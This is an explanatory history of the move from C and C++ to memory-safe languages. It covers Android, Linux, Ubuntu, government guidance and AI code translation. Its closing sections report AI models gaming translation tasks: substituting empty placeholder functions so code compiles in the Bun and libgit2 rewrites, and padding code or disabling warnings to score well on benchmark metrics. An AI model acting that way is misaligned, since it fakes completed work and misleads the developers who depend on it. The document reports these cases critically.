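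Rust may not be the only reason for these results. Programmers often use it for new components, while many C++ changes are to old programs in which a small edit can break something far away. The engineers who chose to learn Rust early may also have been better than average, although this matters less now that Android's developers write about as much new Rust as C++. Review times improved markedly between 2023 and 2024, and Vander Stoep guesses that this was because the team had become more experienced with Rust. If so, a firm that has just switched is unlikely to get the same results in its first year.

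The figures also leave out much of the expense of switching, including the hours programmers spent writing the code, their training, and the tools Google built to connect Rust with C++. A large company can spread that expense over thousands of programmers. Still, the figures suggest that an experienced team no longer had to trade speed of development for safety when writing new code. In the example at the end of the previous section, the firm spent one extra engineer-year writing a component in Rust and took two years to recover that time. It would recover the time sooner with fewer revisions and rollbacks.

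Rust also saved time in Chromium, Google's browser project, by making some sandboxes unnecessary. Chromium's "rule of two" forbids a program to combine all three of untrusted input, a memory-unsafe language and high privileges. A C++ program that decodes images from the web therefore has to run in a sandbox, and the browser spends time starting a separate process and passing data to and from it. When Chromium's engineers removed the sandbox from their Rust QR code generator, the generator became 20 times faster. A larger component would gain much less, because drawing a QR code is such a small job that the sandbox had taken up most of the time. Chromium has also replaced its C++ parsers for PNG images, web fonts and the data format JSON with Rust versions. These parsers were worth rewriting despite their age because they are small and any web page can send them hostile input.

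### Linux

One company controls Android, whereas Linux depends on people who don't work for each other. *Rust for Linux* (Ojeda, 2025) reports that 1,918 developers and 203 companies contributed to the kernel in a single nine-week development cycle. About 1,800 maintainers each decide which changes to accept into their own part of the kernel.

The case for Rust in Linux was much the same as in Android. In 2019 Alex Gaynor and Geoffrey Thomas told a Linux security conference that memory bugs caused about two thirds of the kernel's vulnerabilities. Slashdot's *Rust in Linux's Kernel 'is No Longer Experimental'* recounts that supporters wanted to use Rust for new drivers and other new parts, and never planned to rewrite the whole kernel. Linus Torvalds, who created Linux, accepted the first Rust code in 2022, officially as an experiment to see whether the language suited the kernel.

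Some Linux maintainers objected to Rust for a practical reason. A Rust driver has to use kernel services written in C, such as memory allocation, so somebody must write a Rust wrapper for each service. Kernel developers constantly change these internal C functions, and whoever changes one normally corrects all the code that calls it. With Rust in the kernel, some of that code is in a language they may not know. The maintainer of the C code may therefore get extra work from a safety improvement that benefits the driver's author.

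The dispute became bitter. Wedson Almeida Filho, a leader of the Rust for Linux project, resigned in August 2024, complaining of "nontechnical nonsense". A few months later Christoph Hellwig, who maintained the code that lets devices read and write memory directly, refused to accept a Rust wrapper for it. The wrapper was in a separate directory and left his C code unchanged, but he didn't want a kernel in two languages. Torvalds eventually told him that maintainers were free to ignore Rust but couldn't stop other people from writing Rust code that used their C functions. One commenter on LWN (2025), a news site for Linux developers, found the maintainers' opposition hard to explain on technical grounds, and another disagreed.

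LWN's *The (successful) end of the kernel Rust experiment* (2025) reports that the leading Linux maintainers agreed at their annual summit in December 2025 that Rust was now a core part of the kernel. Miguel Ojeda, who leads the kernel's Rust project, then removed the section of the documentation that called it an experiment. That section still said the kernel contained no Rust drivers fit for everyday use, although millions of Android devices were already running one. In the note to his patch, *rust: conclude the Rust experiment* (2025), Ojeda wrote that he hoped the decision would encourage companies to give their kernel developers time to learn Rust. The experimental label had probably discouraged some companies, because training developers in a language that might be removed is a risky investment. Linux 7.0 was released without the label in April 2026, according to Linux Pro Magazine's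 *Kernel 7.0 Is a Bit More Rusty* (2026).

Nearly all of the Linux kernel is still in C. In April 2025 it had about 34 million lines of C and 25,000 lines of Rust, less than 0.1%. Ojeda reported in December that the amount of Rust had more than quadrupled in a year, even excluding a library copied from outside the kernel. *Linux 7.2 supera 43 milioni di righe* (IlSoftware.it) reports that Linux 7.2 contained 33.65 million lines of code in mid-2026. Rust would need about 337,000 lines to reach 1% of that, and four times the April figure is only 100,000.

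Rust's share of the kernel's code understates its importance. AMD's graphics drivers have more than 6 million lines of code, much of it automatically generated lists of hardware settings. Binder had only about 11,000 lines in its C version, but every Android app depends on it to communicate with other apps and with the system. Google's engineers rewrote Binder in Rust, and the new version entered the kernel in Linux 6.18. Carlos Llamas of Google says it does everything the C version did and is often faster (Phoronix, *Google's "Painful To Maintain" Binder C Linux Driver Being Removed*). Maintainers have accepted his patch to delete the C version, and the deletion should take effect in Linux 7.4.

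Llamas explains that Binder's C driver, which was over 15 years old, had become more and more complex, and that programmers kept running into vulnerabilities when they added features. Old code becomes safer if nobody changes it. But when people keep changing a program, as they did with Binder, its age is a poor guide to whether it should be rewritten.

For now, the kernel can use Rust mainly in optional parts, such as drivers, because the standard Rust compiler relies on LLVM, which doesn't support every type of processor that Linux runs on. If an essential part of the kernel needed Rust, Linux would stop working on the processors LLVM doesn't support. A second compiler, gccrs, is meant to solve this by building on GCC, the compiler traditionally used for Linux. By mid-2026 it could handle only simple programs, according to Tux Machines' *LWN Articles About Linux Kernel* (2026). Ojeda also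 names compiler support as the obstacle to using Rust in essential parts, in a comment on LWN, *Lines by C vs Rust* (2026). Android never faced this obstacle because its phones use only a few types of processor.

Greg Kroah-Hartman, who maintains the stable versions of the Linux kernel, was once sceptical of Rust but now recommends it over C for future kernel development, according to *Rust contribuera au succès de Linux et rendra la programmation plus ludique* (2026). One of his arguments is that AI tools are finding a large number of bugs. Maintainers now have very little time, and Rust's compiler catches many common mistakes before a maintainer has to read the code.

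Much less information is available about Windows. Programmers commenting on LWN's report about the end of the experiment said that Microsoft had also shipped Rust in the Windows kernel, in parts of the windowing system. One of them mentioned complaints that the Rust code stops the whole computer when something supposedly impossible happens. A bounds check should stop in that situation, but the crash is unpleasant for the user. Microsoft is also researching how to translate its old C and C++ code automatically.

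### Ubuntu's rewritten utilities

Canonical, the company behind the Ubuntu version of Linux, went against the Android team's advice and replaced old, stable code. Every Linux system has small commands for everyday tasks, such as `cp` to copy a file and `rm` to delete one. Most systems use the GNU project's versions, coreutils, which are written in C and date back about 40 years. Volunteers had written a replacement in Rust, uutils, and Canonical made it the default in Ubuntu 25.10, in October 2025. Canonical wanted to test the new tools widely before releasing 26.04, a version it supports for many years.

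Canonical's reviewers soon had serious concerns, so the company hired the security firm Zellic to examine the code. Zellic found 113 problems in two rounds (Ubuntu, *An update on rust-coreutils*, 2026). The first round covered the most sensitive commands and found 73 problems, of which Zellic rated seven critical and eleven high (Coopersmith, *Security audit of rust-coreutils*, 2026). Canonical published 44 of the 113 problems as CVEs, entries in the public catalogue of security vulnerabilities.

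None of the 44 was a memory bug, according to corrode's *Bugs Rust Won't Catch* (2026). The largest group involved changes that happen between two steps of a program. For example, the `install` command deleted an old file and then created a new one with the same name. Between the two steps, another user of the machine could create a link with that name pointing to the system's password file. If an administrator was running the command, it would follow the link and overwrite the password file. Rust's compiler can't prevent this, because every memory access is correct and the change happens outside the program. Corrode thinks Rust makes this mistake a little easier than C does, because the most convenient functions in Rust's standard library look up a file by name each time instead of reusing the file they already opened.

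Other bugs came from small differences between the new commands and the old ones. In GNU's version, `kill -1` is incomplete because it lacks a process number. The Rust version took it as an instruction to stop every process the user was allowed to stop. The Rust version of `rm` refused to delete the current directory if the user typed `.`, but deleted everything inside it if the user typed `./`. The Rust version's developers had to relearn what GNU's developers had learned about such cases over decades.

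Canonical says the uutils developers have fixed the vast majority of the problems. But it kept GNU's `cp`, `mv` and `rm` in Ubuntu 26.04 because the Rust versions were vulnerable to the two-step attack. It plans to complete the switch in 26.10. In *uutils coreutils CVEs*, Funk (2026) found at least three of the published flaws in a fully updated copy of 26.04. In one case, a command saved its output in a file that other users could read. Funk works on the GNU version and admits he may be overestimating the bugs' practical effect.

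The rewrite did remove a real danger. Corrode lists nine memory bugs that GNU's developers have fixed in their utilities since 2021, including several buffer overflows, and the Rust version has had no known memory bugs. (Corrode sells Rust training and advice, but it concedes that the audit can't prove the Rust version has none.) The bug counts aren't comparable, because Zellic didn't audit the GNU code as it did the Rust code. A similar audit might well have found more bugs in GNU's tools.

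Even so, Ubuntu's experience is what one would expect from Google's formula. GNU's utilities were old and changed slowly, so they probably had few memory vulnerabilities left to remove. The rewrite replaced them with new code, which had the ordinary mistakes of new code in any language. Google's figure of 0.2 vulnerabilities per million lines counts only memory bugs, so it doesn't measure these mistakes. The rewrite also brought in more outside code. A reader of Canonical's announcement asked whether anyone had audited the packages that the new utilities use. An Ubuntu developer responded by describing work on a tool that identifies packages with known vulnerabilities, and later agreed that it would not detect new ones. According to a later post in the discussion, the list of packages had 523 entries.

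## 2022 to 2026: the campaign by US and allied security agencies

Google, Mozilla and Canonical adopted Rust without any government telling them to. In late 2022, US security agencies began urging other software makers to move away from C and C++ too. Over the next three years, the agencies and their allies issued a series of requests that they had no power to enforce.

### The Consumer Reports meeting

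On 27 October 2022 Consumer Reports, a US non-profit that tests products for its members, hosted an online meeting of about 25 people to discuss how to bring memory-safe languages into wider use. It publishes a guide to staying safe online, and its staff had realised that such advice could not protect anyone from memory bugs. Someone buying a home router can't tell which language its software is written in, and probably couldn't find a safer router anyway. The guests included Bob Lord of CISA, officials from two White House offices, and Alex Gaynor and Miguel Ojeda, who had both worked on bringing Rust to Linux.

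Participants from industry thought companies had too little social or commercial reason to deal with so much old code, and would need pressure from regulators or the market. Government purchasing could supply some of that pressure. But a government couldn't insist on memory-safe routers, because nobody made one that was memory-safe throughout. It might instead require memory safety in new components that suppliers wrote for it, or ask each supplier for a memory-safety roadmap, a plan for removing memory-unsafe code over time.

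The group also considered ranking companies by their memory bugs, and creating a label, like the one on food, to show how much of a program was written in a memory-safe language or had been tested by fuzzing. Some feared that companies would learn to score well without making their products safer. The data for a fair ranking also didn't exist. Apple's security bulletins, for example, gave too little detail for outsiders to tell a memory bug from a logic error. In the end, Consumer Reports recommended that companies publish roadmaps voluntarily, and said it particularly hoped Microsoft and Apple would do so.

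Consumer Reports hoped to learn from older safety campaigns. In 1965 Ralph Nader told the public in *Unsafe at Any Speed* that carmakers were resisting safety features they had already patented. Memory bugs are harder to campaign about because few people can picture a use-after-free. The participants conceded that most technology journalists lacked the engineering knowledge to judge the bugs in a phone.

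### From the NSA's advice to a request for roadmaps

Two weeks after the meeting, on 10 November 2022, the NSA (2022) published *Software Memory Safety*, the information sheet mentioned earlier for its account of the costs. The NSA advised software developers and the organisations that run their programs to "consider making a strategic shift" from C and C++ to a memory-safe language when possible, and also to use testing tools and partial protections. The advice was voluntary and had no deadline.

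The agencies asked for much more a year later. CISA published *The Case for Memory Safe Roadmaps* (2023) jointly with the NSA, the FBI and the cybersecurity authorities of Australia, Canada, the United Kingdom and New Zealand. CISA (2023) announced it on 6 December as part of Secure by Design, its campaign to make software companies take more responsibility for their customers' security. The agencies addressed senior executives at every software maker because they saw memory safety as a matter of business strategy. A programmer can't decide to spend two years' budget on retraining. The agencies wanted the chief executive or another business executive to sign the company's roadmap, and the company to publicly name the senior staff responsible for it.

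A roadmap should have six parts. The last column of the table shows what an imaginary router maker might write.

| Part | What the agencies wanted | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Phases | Stages with dates and results, such as comparing languages, a trial, finding the most dangerous unsafe code and rewriting it | Replace the code that reads network messages by June 2027 |
| Date for new code | The day after which the company will write new code only in a memory-safe language | 1 January 2026 |
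| Training | Time for programmers to learn to write, debug, build and test in the new language | Eight weeks for each programmer |
| Outside code | A plan for libraries in C and C++, including open-source ones | Sandbox the C encryption library until a safe one is ready |
| Progress reports | Regular public updates, perhaps every three or six months | January and July |
| Vulnerability records | The type of coding error behind every vulnerability the company publishes | All records complete from 2025 |

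In the guide the agencies admitted that the transition would take years and significant investment. They expected most developers to mix safe and unsafe code for the foreseeable future, since nobody could soon rewrite all the widely used C libraries. Makers of industrial control equipment and small devices had fewer safe languages to choose from and would first need proof that these were fast and reliable enough. (Rust was already an option on some small devices, but not on all of them.)

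The agencies' advice on where to begin was close to Google's practice in Android. They recommended starting with new and smaller projects, then replacing self-contained components, especially those that handle data from untrusted sources. They also suggested running the old and new versions of a component side by side until their outputs consistently matched. This might have caught the `kill -1` bug in Ubuntu's new utilities.

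A company could follow this guidance fully and still change little for years, because it chose its own dates and nobody checked its progress. But customers can ask about a public date, and the company's engineers can cite it when they request funding. The request for vulnerability records may have been as useful as the rest of the roadmap. Outsiders can tell whether a company's memory bugs are becoming rarer only if the company publishes the cause of each vulnerability, and the agencies complained that some notable companies did not.

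### The White House asks for better measurements too

On 26 February 2024 the Office of the National Cyber Director, which advises the US president, published *Back to the Building Blocks*, a report for software and hardware makers and the research community. According to the White House's *ONCD Rallies Industry, Academia, and Civil Society to Join Effort* (2024), the office considered the choice of programming language the most effective way for makers to reduce memory vulnerabilities. It accepted that using a memory-safe language might not be feasible in some situations.

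The White House's *Technical Community Convenes to Accelerate Innovation on Memory Safe Technologies* (2024) lists two routes besides memory-safe languages: safer chips, such as CHERI, and formal methods, in which engineers prove mathematically that a program behaves as its specification requires. A proof can cover errors unrelated to memory, but producing one for a large program takes so much work that few companies try.

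In the report, the White House also asked researchers for ways to measure how secure software is. Suppose two firms sell similar routers, and one has spent an extra $5 per unit on memory safety. Buyers who can't see the difference will choose the cheaper router, so the careful firm loses sales. A reliable measure would let that firm charge for its extra work. But the White House called this one of the hardest open problems in software research, which experts had been working on for decades. Five months after the report, dozens of scientists and engineers met in Seattle for a workshop on memory safety that it had inspired.

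The White House (2024) published the report with statements of support from companies, academics and civil-society groups. The report could attract more attention than a CISA guide, but like the others, it was advice that no company had to follow.

Governments also funded work on memory safety. The British government had put £70 million into CHERI through its Digital Security by Design programme, and CISA and its partners report that industry added £117 million. With this support, Arm shipped a prototype CHERI processor in January 2022. In the United States, DARPA funded research on automatically translating old C code into Rust. Subsidies like these lower the cost of memory safety for every later user, whereas a company that writes a roadmap bears the whole cost itself.

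### The list of bad practices and its deadline

The strongest language came in October 2024, when CISA published *Product Security Bad Practices* (2024), written with the FBI. It lists practices to avoid in software for critical infrastructure, such as power and water supplies, and for other functions the country depends on. The agencies called it "dangerous" to start a new product line of this kind in C or C++ if a memory-safe alternative was readily available. They applied the same word to failing to publish a memory-safety roadmap for existing products by 1 January 2026. They also strongly encouraged all other software makers to avoid the listed practices.

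The list's wording was alarming, but CISA and the FBI called it voluntary and non-binding. The deadline applied only to the plan, so a company could meet it without replacing any code. The agencies asked companies to focus the plan on the riskiest code, such as programs that read network traffic or perform encryption, and to show that it would greatly reduce memory vulnerabilities and that they were making a reasonable effort to follow it.

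Products whose makers had announced that support would end before 2030 were exempt. This makes some sense for stable software. By Google's formula, with the 2.5-year average lifetime of vulnerabilities in Android and Chromium, code that nobody changes loses about 80% of its undiscovered memory vulnerabilities in four years:

$$1 - e^{-4/2.5} \approx 0.80$$

But researchers examine Android far more closely than they examine the control software of a water pump. The exemption also gave makers a small reason to announce an earlier end of support, after which customers who kept the product would get no security updates.

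On 17 January 2025, three days before the change of administration, CISA (2025) announced a second version that took account of 78 public comments. Under the first version, a manufacturer could meet the recommendation on memory safety by using either a safe language or hardware that prevents memory bugs. In the second, CISA and the FBI recommended safe languages for all new product lines and mentioned hardware only as a way to reduce the danger while old code remained. This gave a smaller role to CHERI, which the White House report had treated as a separate way to achieve memory safety. The deadline became "by the end of 2025", which was in practice the same as before.

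Although the list is voluntary, a hospital breached through a memory bug could cite it in court as evidence that the software's maker had taken less care than the government thought reasonable. Livesay (2025), in *CISA updates bad practices guide for product security based on stakeholder input*, calls the list controversial and reports that some stakeholders saw it as a possible first step towards making software companies liable for insecure products. A company's lawyers might also have advised against publishing a roadmap, because a missed date would help a plaintiff.

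### The guide of June 2025

The NSA and CISA published *Memory Safe Languages: Reducing Vulnerabilities in Modern Software Development* on 24 June 2025, this time without the FBI or the allied agencies. The NSA (2025) urged organisations to consider whether memory-safe languages were practical for them. It told software producers, especially those that supply military and intelligence systems or critical infrastructure, to plan for these languages and begin using them. It stressed that they needn't rewrite all their existing code, and offered advice on making C and C++ safer where a switch wasn't practical.

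"Consider" is much milder than "dangerous", but the difference may owe as much to the NSA's style as to the change of administration between the two documents. The NSA had also used "consider" in 2022, under President Biden. CISA kept its earlier position. Its *New Guidance Released for Reducing Memory-Related Vulnerabilities* called memory-safe languages the most comprehensive remedy for memory bugs and a central part of Secure by Design, and referred readers to the roadmaps guide. It didn't repeat the deadline, which was then six months away.

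### The software industry's objections

In September 2023, shortly before the roadmaps guide came out, the Business Software Alliance (BSA), a trade association whose members include Microsoft, published *Memory Safety: A Call for Strategic Adoption*. It recommended better tools, more training and prioritizing new code over converting old programs. Researchers at the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, replied in DFRLab's *The Great Despiser*. They found the recommendations reasonable but poorly argued, with no data or citations.

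The BSA argued that it would be unwise for governments to simply require everyone to convert their code. The Atlantic Council researchers answered that nobody had proposed this. The agencies' guides support the researchers on this point, since the agencies, much like the BSA, recommended starting with new and smaller projects. The underlying disagreement was about who had to provide evidence. The BSA wanted evidence that switching was the best use of limited money, while the researchers thought two decades of vulnerability figures were already sufficient and that doubters should produce figures of their own.

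Some of the BSA's objections have held up well. It warned that converting old programs would introduce other kinds of vulnerabilities. The researchers challenged it to name a kind as common as memory bugs. But a mature program may have few memory bugs left for a rewrite to remove, as was probably the case with Ubuntu's utilities. The BSA also thought that writing new programs in safe languages would probably improve security more for the same money than converting old ones. Google's figures on the age of code support this as a general rule. The researchers replied that some existing programs are critical enough to be worth rewriting anyway, which fits Binder and Chromium's parsers.

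The claim that many companies had already dealt with memory bugs by scanning their code was weaker. Microsoft, Google and Apple had spent heavily on scanning and partial protection, but memory bugs still made up most of their serious vulnerabilities. Smaller firms with the same tools are unlikely to have done better. The BSA also argued that customers might not benefit from a safer version because they are slow to install updates. As the researchers pointed out, the same reasoning would count against fixing any vulnerability.

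The two sides had different languages in mind when they discussed training. The BSA wrote that many developers had no experience with memory-safe languages. DFRLab replied that the four most popular languages, Java, Python, JavaScript and C#, are all memory-safe. That is true, but a firm that writes device drivers can't use most of them, and it would struggle to find experienced Rust programmers. The researchers conceded that Rust was a young language with relatively few experts.

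The most serious objection was that other security measures might do more good for the same money. Multi-factor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity besides a password, can be fairly cheap to add, and attackers steal many passwords, so a company that still lacks it might be right to add it first. The BSA gave no figures for the comparison, and the researchers complained that its members were better placed than almost anyone to supply them. They also criticised the government for making no serious effort to list the most critical software or to estimate what rewriting it would cost and prevent. Without such estimates, anyone can delay any safety measure indefinitely by arguing that money is limited.

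### Stroustrup's defence of C++

Bjarne Stroustrup answered the NSA in a paper for the C++ standards committee in December 2022. He objected that the NSA treated C and C++ as a single language and overlooked decades of work on making C++ safer. He also argued that safety means more than memory safety. A program that controls a brake can fail because it responds too late or runs out of memory, even if it never accesses memory incorrectly. He thought that the committee should let programmers choose the kinds of safety they need, and that old code should become safer gradually. He made similar complaints after the White House report of 2024.

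The NSA did write "C/C++" in its sheet, and the combined term hides a real difference between the two languages. A hardened C++ standard library provides bounds checks with little runtime overhead, while C's built-in arrays have none. But a C++ compiler still accepts nearly all of the old, dangerous style, so a customer who learns that a product is in C++ can't tell which style its programmers used. The roadmaps guide was more careful. It described several attempts to make C and C++ safer, and cited an opinion on safety that Stroustrup had written with other committee members.

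Stroustrup's argument depended on the C++ committee producing a version of the language whose safety a compiler could enforce. The profiles he favoured weren't ready for C++26, so software makers that had counted on them still had no standard way to enforce safety through the compiler when the deadline for roadmaps passed.

### Did the campaign favour companies already using Rust?

A company that has already paid for a safety measure may want governments to require it of everyone. Suppose a large firm with 2,000 programmers spends $20 million, or $10,000 per programmer, on training and on tools that connect Rust to its old code. A firm with 50 programmers that does the same work for $1 million spends $20,000 per programmer. A strict rule would hurt the smaller firm more, and the large one might gain customers as a result.

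Large companies took part in the campaign. The agencies thanked Microsoft for its contributions to the roadmaps guide, and a Google employee attended the Consumer Reports meeting. But Microsoft also belonged to the BSA, which urged caution, and Consumer Reports had singled out Microsoft and Apple as companies to press. Large firms own a lot of the old C and C++ code that a roadmap has to cover, and the Rust compiler and most of its libraries are free to everyone. Large companies may well have gained a better reputation and more influence over the guidance, but the requests were voluntary, and only a binding rule could have given them an advantage by raising competitors' costs.

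### After the deadline

There seems to be no public count of the makers that had published roadmaps by the end of 2025. CISA didn't ask companies to submit their roadmaps and kept no public register of them, so an outsider would have to search each company's website. It would also be hard to decide what to count. Whether Google's published white paper on its approach to memory safety is a roadmap, for example, depends on how strictly one applies the six parts. Other companies may have had internal plans that they didn't want to publish. Without a count, nobody could praise the makers that complied or embarrass those that didn't, though the lack of one doesn't prove that makers ignored the request.

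No US law or general purchasing rule seems to have made the roadmaps compulsory either, although the Atlantic Council researchers mention proposed legislation on memory safety. From 2024, companies that sold software to US government agencies had to sign a form confirming, among other things, that they protected the computers on which they built the software and checked it for vulnerabilities. The form didn't cover programming languages or roadmaps. In June 2025 President Trump cancelled a Biden plan for CISA to check the signed forms, and in January 2026 the White House budget office let each agency decide whether to require them. Consumer Reports had discussed using purchasing to encourage memory safety in 2022, but the government never did so on any large scale.

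CISA lost about a third of its staff in 2025 through dismissals, buyouts and resignations. Bob Lord and Lauren Zabierek, who had led Secure by Design, left in April. The White House report moved to an archive of the Biden administration's web pages. The guide of June 2025 shows that the campaign survived in some form, but CISA had fewer people to call companies, remind them of the deadline or publicise good roadmaps. Such cuts weaken a request that depends on persuasion more than they weaken a law, because a law remains in force after the officials who wrote it leave.

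### The EU Cyber Resilience Act

The European Union instead made security a condition of selling products with digital elements, from routers and smart televisions to operating systems. The Cyber Resilience Act, which became law in 2024, requires makers to assess a product's risks, sell it without known exploitable vulnerabilities, limit the ways an attacker can reach it, and use suitable techniques to reduce the harm from an attack. The Act doesn't require any particular programming language, so a maker can meet these duties with Rust, but probably also with well-tested C++ and the usual partial protections.

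The Act could encourage memory safety indirectly, by making insecure code more expensive for the company that sells it. Makers generally have to provide free security updates for at least five years, unless people are likely to use the product for less time. Imagine a maker whose C++ product has 20 memory vulnerabilities a year, each of which costs €50,000 to investigate, fix and test. Over five years it will spend

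$$20 \times 5 \times 50{,}000 = 5{,}000{,}000$$

euros on them. If a safe language prevents nine tenths of these vulnerabilities, the maker saves €4.5 million and can set that against the cost of switching. Without the Act it could have stopped issuing updates after a year or two and left its customers to bear the risk. Economists would say that the Act turns part of an externality into an ordinary business expense.

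The effect will be smaller for companies that already supported their products for years, such as Microsoft and Apple. It should be larger for makers of cheap connected devices, who often didn't. But many of these devices have little memory and run C code from several suppliers, so their makers may find it cheaper to buy a better-maintained C library than to change language.

Unlike CISA's requests, the Act carries penalties. A company that breaks the Act's main security requirements can be fined up to €15 million or 2.5% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. From 11 September 2026, the Act requires makers to report vulnerabilities that attackers are actively exploiting. Most of its other duties apply from 11 December 2027, so in October 2026 it is too early to see whether the Act has changed which languages makers use for new products.

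## 2025 to 2026: AI systems that translate old code

The agencies' campaign did not make old code cheaper to replace, and rewriting was still the largest cost of switching for most owners of C and C++ code. Wallach cites an industry estimate of $1 trillion for a billion lines, or $1,000 a line. From 2025, researchers and companies tried to reduce this cost with large language models, AI systems that generate text and code.

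### What C code leaves out

Anyone who translates C into safe Rust has to recover information that the C programmer knew but never wrote down. Here is a typical line:

```c
char *name = get_name(user);
```

The function returns the address of some text. The text may be a new copy, which the calling code must later free, or it may still belong to `user`. C uses `char *` for both, but Rust uses `String` for owned text and `&str` for borrowed text, so the translator has to choose. The information needed to choose may be in the body of `get_name`, in the code that calls it, or only in a comment.

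Sometimes C code doesn't show what type of data a pointer leads to. Arvinte and Cornelius (2026), in *IDEAS for TRACTOR*, describe a data structure containing a pointer to an unspecified type. A function elsewhere in the program showed that the pointer always led to a lookup index. When their tool gave that function to a language model, the model chose the right Rust type in all ten attempts. A wrong choice can take a lot of work to fix, because hundreds of functions may use the structure, and their translations would have to change too.

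A translator can avoid these decisions by copying C's pointers directly into unsafe Rust. An older tool called C2Rust does this automatically. Okhravi and colleagues give the example of a C program that prints "Hello World". A Rust programmer would write it in three lines, but C2Rust produces eleven, which call C's own printing function from inside unsafe code. A program translated this way would be in Rust but would keep most of its old memory bugs.

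People can do better. The participants in *Translating C To Rust* produced safe Rust from real C programs. Language models can also do this for short programs. Wallach gave Google's Gemini a C program that checks a password. The program has much the same bug as the `is_admin` example at the start of this history, in which a long password overwrites the variable that records success. Gemini returned safe Rust without the bug, gave the password variable a clearer name and handled the case where the user types nothing.

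### DARPA's TRACTOR programme

DARPA announced its TRACTOR programme (Translating All C to Rust) in July 2024, and six teams began work in June 2025. Barrett-Wilt's *Translating Legacy Code for a Safer Future* (2025) reports that one of them, a group from four universities, received $5 million. The programme aims to produce Rust of the quality and style that a skilled Rust programmer would write, according to DARPA's *Translating All C to Rust*.

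MIT Lincoln Laboratory tests the teams' tools. By September 2026 it had published two sets of small C programs and three larger projects. The first set leaves out programs that request memory as they run, because ownership is harder to work out in those programs. The second set includes them, as well as programs in which several parts can change the same data. The largest project, at about 100,000 lines, is a modified version of libgit2, a library for the version-control system Git.

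The laboratory scores four qualities, and correctness is the most important. A translation is correct if it gives the same output as the compiled C program on every test. Safety comes next, and the laboratory measures it partly by counting the operations that need unsafe Rust. The laboratory also measures speed and memory use, and reviewers use a five-point scale to rate how natural the Rust looks.

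Some of these measures are easy to satisfy without improving the code. Okhravi and colleagues describe a translation that contained a safe function and an unsafe function that did the same job and never called the safe one. They also saw projects that switched off whole categories of the automatic warnings that count towards the style score. Some people at the Consumer Reports meeting had feared this kind of gaming.

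The laboratory publishes the teams' scores separately from its description of the benchmark. Wallach said in his 2026 keynote that it was too early to tell which team was ahead. Intel's team has published its own results on the second set, which has 80 projects of 150 to 3,000 lines each. The table shows how many projects passed all their tests after translation.

| Language model | Without test feedback | With test feedback |
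|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 63 of 80 | 70 of 80 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 73 of 80 | 75 of 80 |

With feedback, the tool could try again when a translation failed a test. These are good results for small programs, but they come from the team that built the tool, and some projects have only one test. The tests also leave out undefined behaviour, such as writing past the end of an array, where it is least clear what a correct translation should do.

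Intel's team then tried a much larger program, a command-line version of libgit2 with about 112,000 lines of C, and withheld its tests to see how much repair the result would need. The tool produced about 116,000 lines of Rust that compiled and had no unsafe sections. But `git blame`, a command that shows who last changed each line of a file, crashed immediately. In one place the Rust code compared the addresses of two pieces of data instead of their contents. In others, the model had left functions as empty placeholders, which the compiler accepts. A developer working with an AI assistant needed eight hours and about $6.50 of computation to make `git blame` produce exactly the right output on a test project. The other commands had less thorough checks.

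Other tools show the same gap between code that compiles and code that works. *Req2Rust* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that translates C++, which hides more of a program's behaviour than C does. The system first lists everything the old program does that the new one must preserve, then designs the Rust version, and finally checks the code against the list and repairs it. The paper compares it with Anthropic's programming tool Claude Code, using the same language model in both. On seven C++ projects, every translation from either system compiled, but Claude Code's passed 69.5% of the tests and Req2Rust's passed 91.9%. On five modules from the operating system OpenHarmony, the figures were 45.4% and 87.9%. The check against the list accounted for most of the improvement.

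Even 91.9% would be far too low for software that people rely on. Large programs with complicated internal data are harder still. Wang, Paulsen and colleagues (2026) write that earlier systems had not been shown to handle real interpreters, the programs that run code in languages such as Python. Passing tests also doesn't guarantee that the translated code is good. *Code Quality Analysis of Translations from C to Rust* (2026) examined translations of GNU's coreutils, the utilities that Ubuntu replaced. Newer techniques reduced the amount of unsafe code but often introduced slowdowns and new ways for the program to stop unexpectedly.

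### Google's rewrite of giflib

Google's *Scaling Memory Safety* describes how the company used AI to replace giflib, a C library that reads and writes GIF images, with a Rust version in its own software. Like the parsers that Chromium replaced, giflib is small and handles files from untrusted sources. Many programs already call it, so the new version had to be compatible with the old one.

InfoQ's *Google Rewrites Critical C Dependencies to Rust Using AI and Differential Fuzzing* (2026) reports that after the AI translation, Google's engineers compared the old and new versions by differential fuzzing. In this method, a program generates many odd inputs, gives each one to both versions and checks whether they behave differently. No test suite is needed, because the old library's output serves as the expected answer. The method also works well for images, since the same file should always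 produce the same grid of pixels.

The old library's output isn't always right, though. Suppose a GIF file is labelled as 500 pixels wide but contains data for only 400. The C version might read past the end of the data and fill the gap with whatever is stored there, while the Rust version reports an error. The results differ because the rewrite has fixed a bug, and somebody has to recognise this. According to InfoQ, the new library was as fast as the old one, but the project showed that AI translations still need human oversight.

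Differential fuzzing can miss a difference that none of the generated inputs triggers. Runtime Verification, a firm that specialises in proofs about software, converts Rust code into the language of a proof-checking program and proves that no input can cause a given class of bug. This takes more work than fuzzing, but safe Rust makes the proofs easier because the compiler has already ruled out many of the cases a proof about C would have to cover.

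### Bun: half a million lines in 11 days

The largest published AI rewrite for memory safety so far was of Bun, which runs JavaScript programs outside the browser and has over 22 million downloads a month. Jarred Sumner wrote Bun in Zig, a newer language that, like C, leaves programmers to manage memory themselves. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) lists use-after-free errors, out-of-bounds writes and other bugs that his team had fixed in a single version. The team already fuzzed Bun around the clock and ran every change through a tool that detects memory errors.

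Anthropic bought Bun in December 2025, and Sumner used an unreleased version of Anthropic's model Claude Fable 5 for much of the rewrite. He first spent about three hours with the model working out how to express Bun's usual Zig patterns in Rust, and had it record the results in a guide. Other copies of the model then went through every data structure and proposed how long each pointer had to stay valid. These proposals supplied the ownership information that the Zig code lacked.

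After a trial on three files, up to 64 copies of the model translated the other 1,445. For each piece of code, one copy wrote the Rust and two others, which saw only the changes, looked for reasons it was wrong. These reviewers caught some serious bugs, including one where the Rust code passed a block of memory to a C library and then freed it while the library was still using it. The code compiled because the compiler can't see what a C library does with a pointer.

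The first full translation produced about 16,000 compiler errors. When they were told to make the code compile, some copies replaced the faulty functions with placeholders, as had happened with libgit2. Sumner changed the instructions and the reviewers began rejecting such workarounds. The models then worked through Bun's tests, which contain more than a million checks. They could use these tests unchanged because Bun's developers had written them in TypeScript, not Zig. Sumner merged the new code on 14 May 2026, after 11 days, once every test passed on every type of computer that Bun supports.

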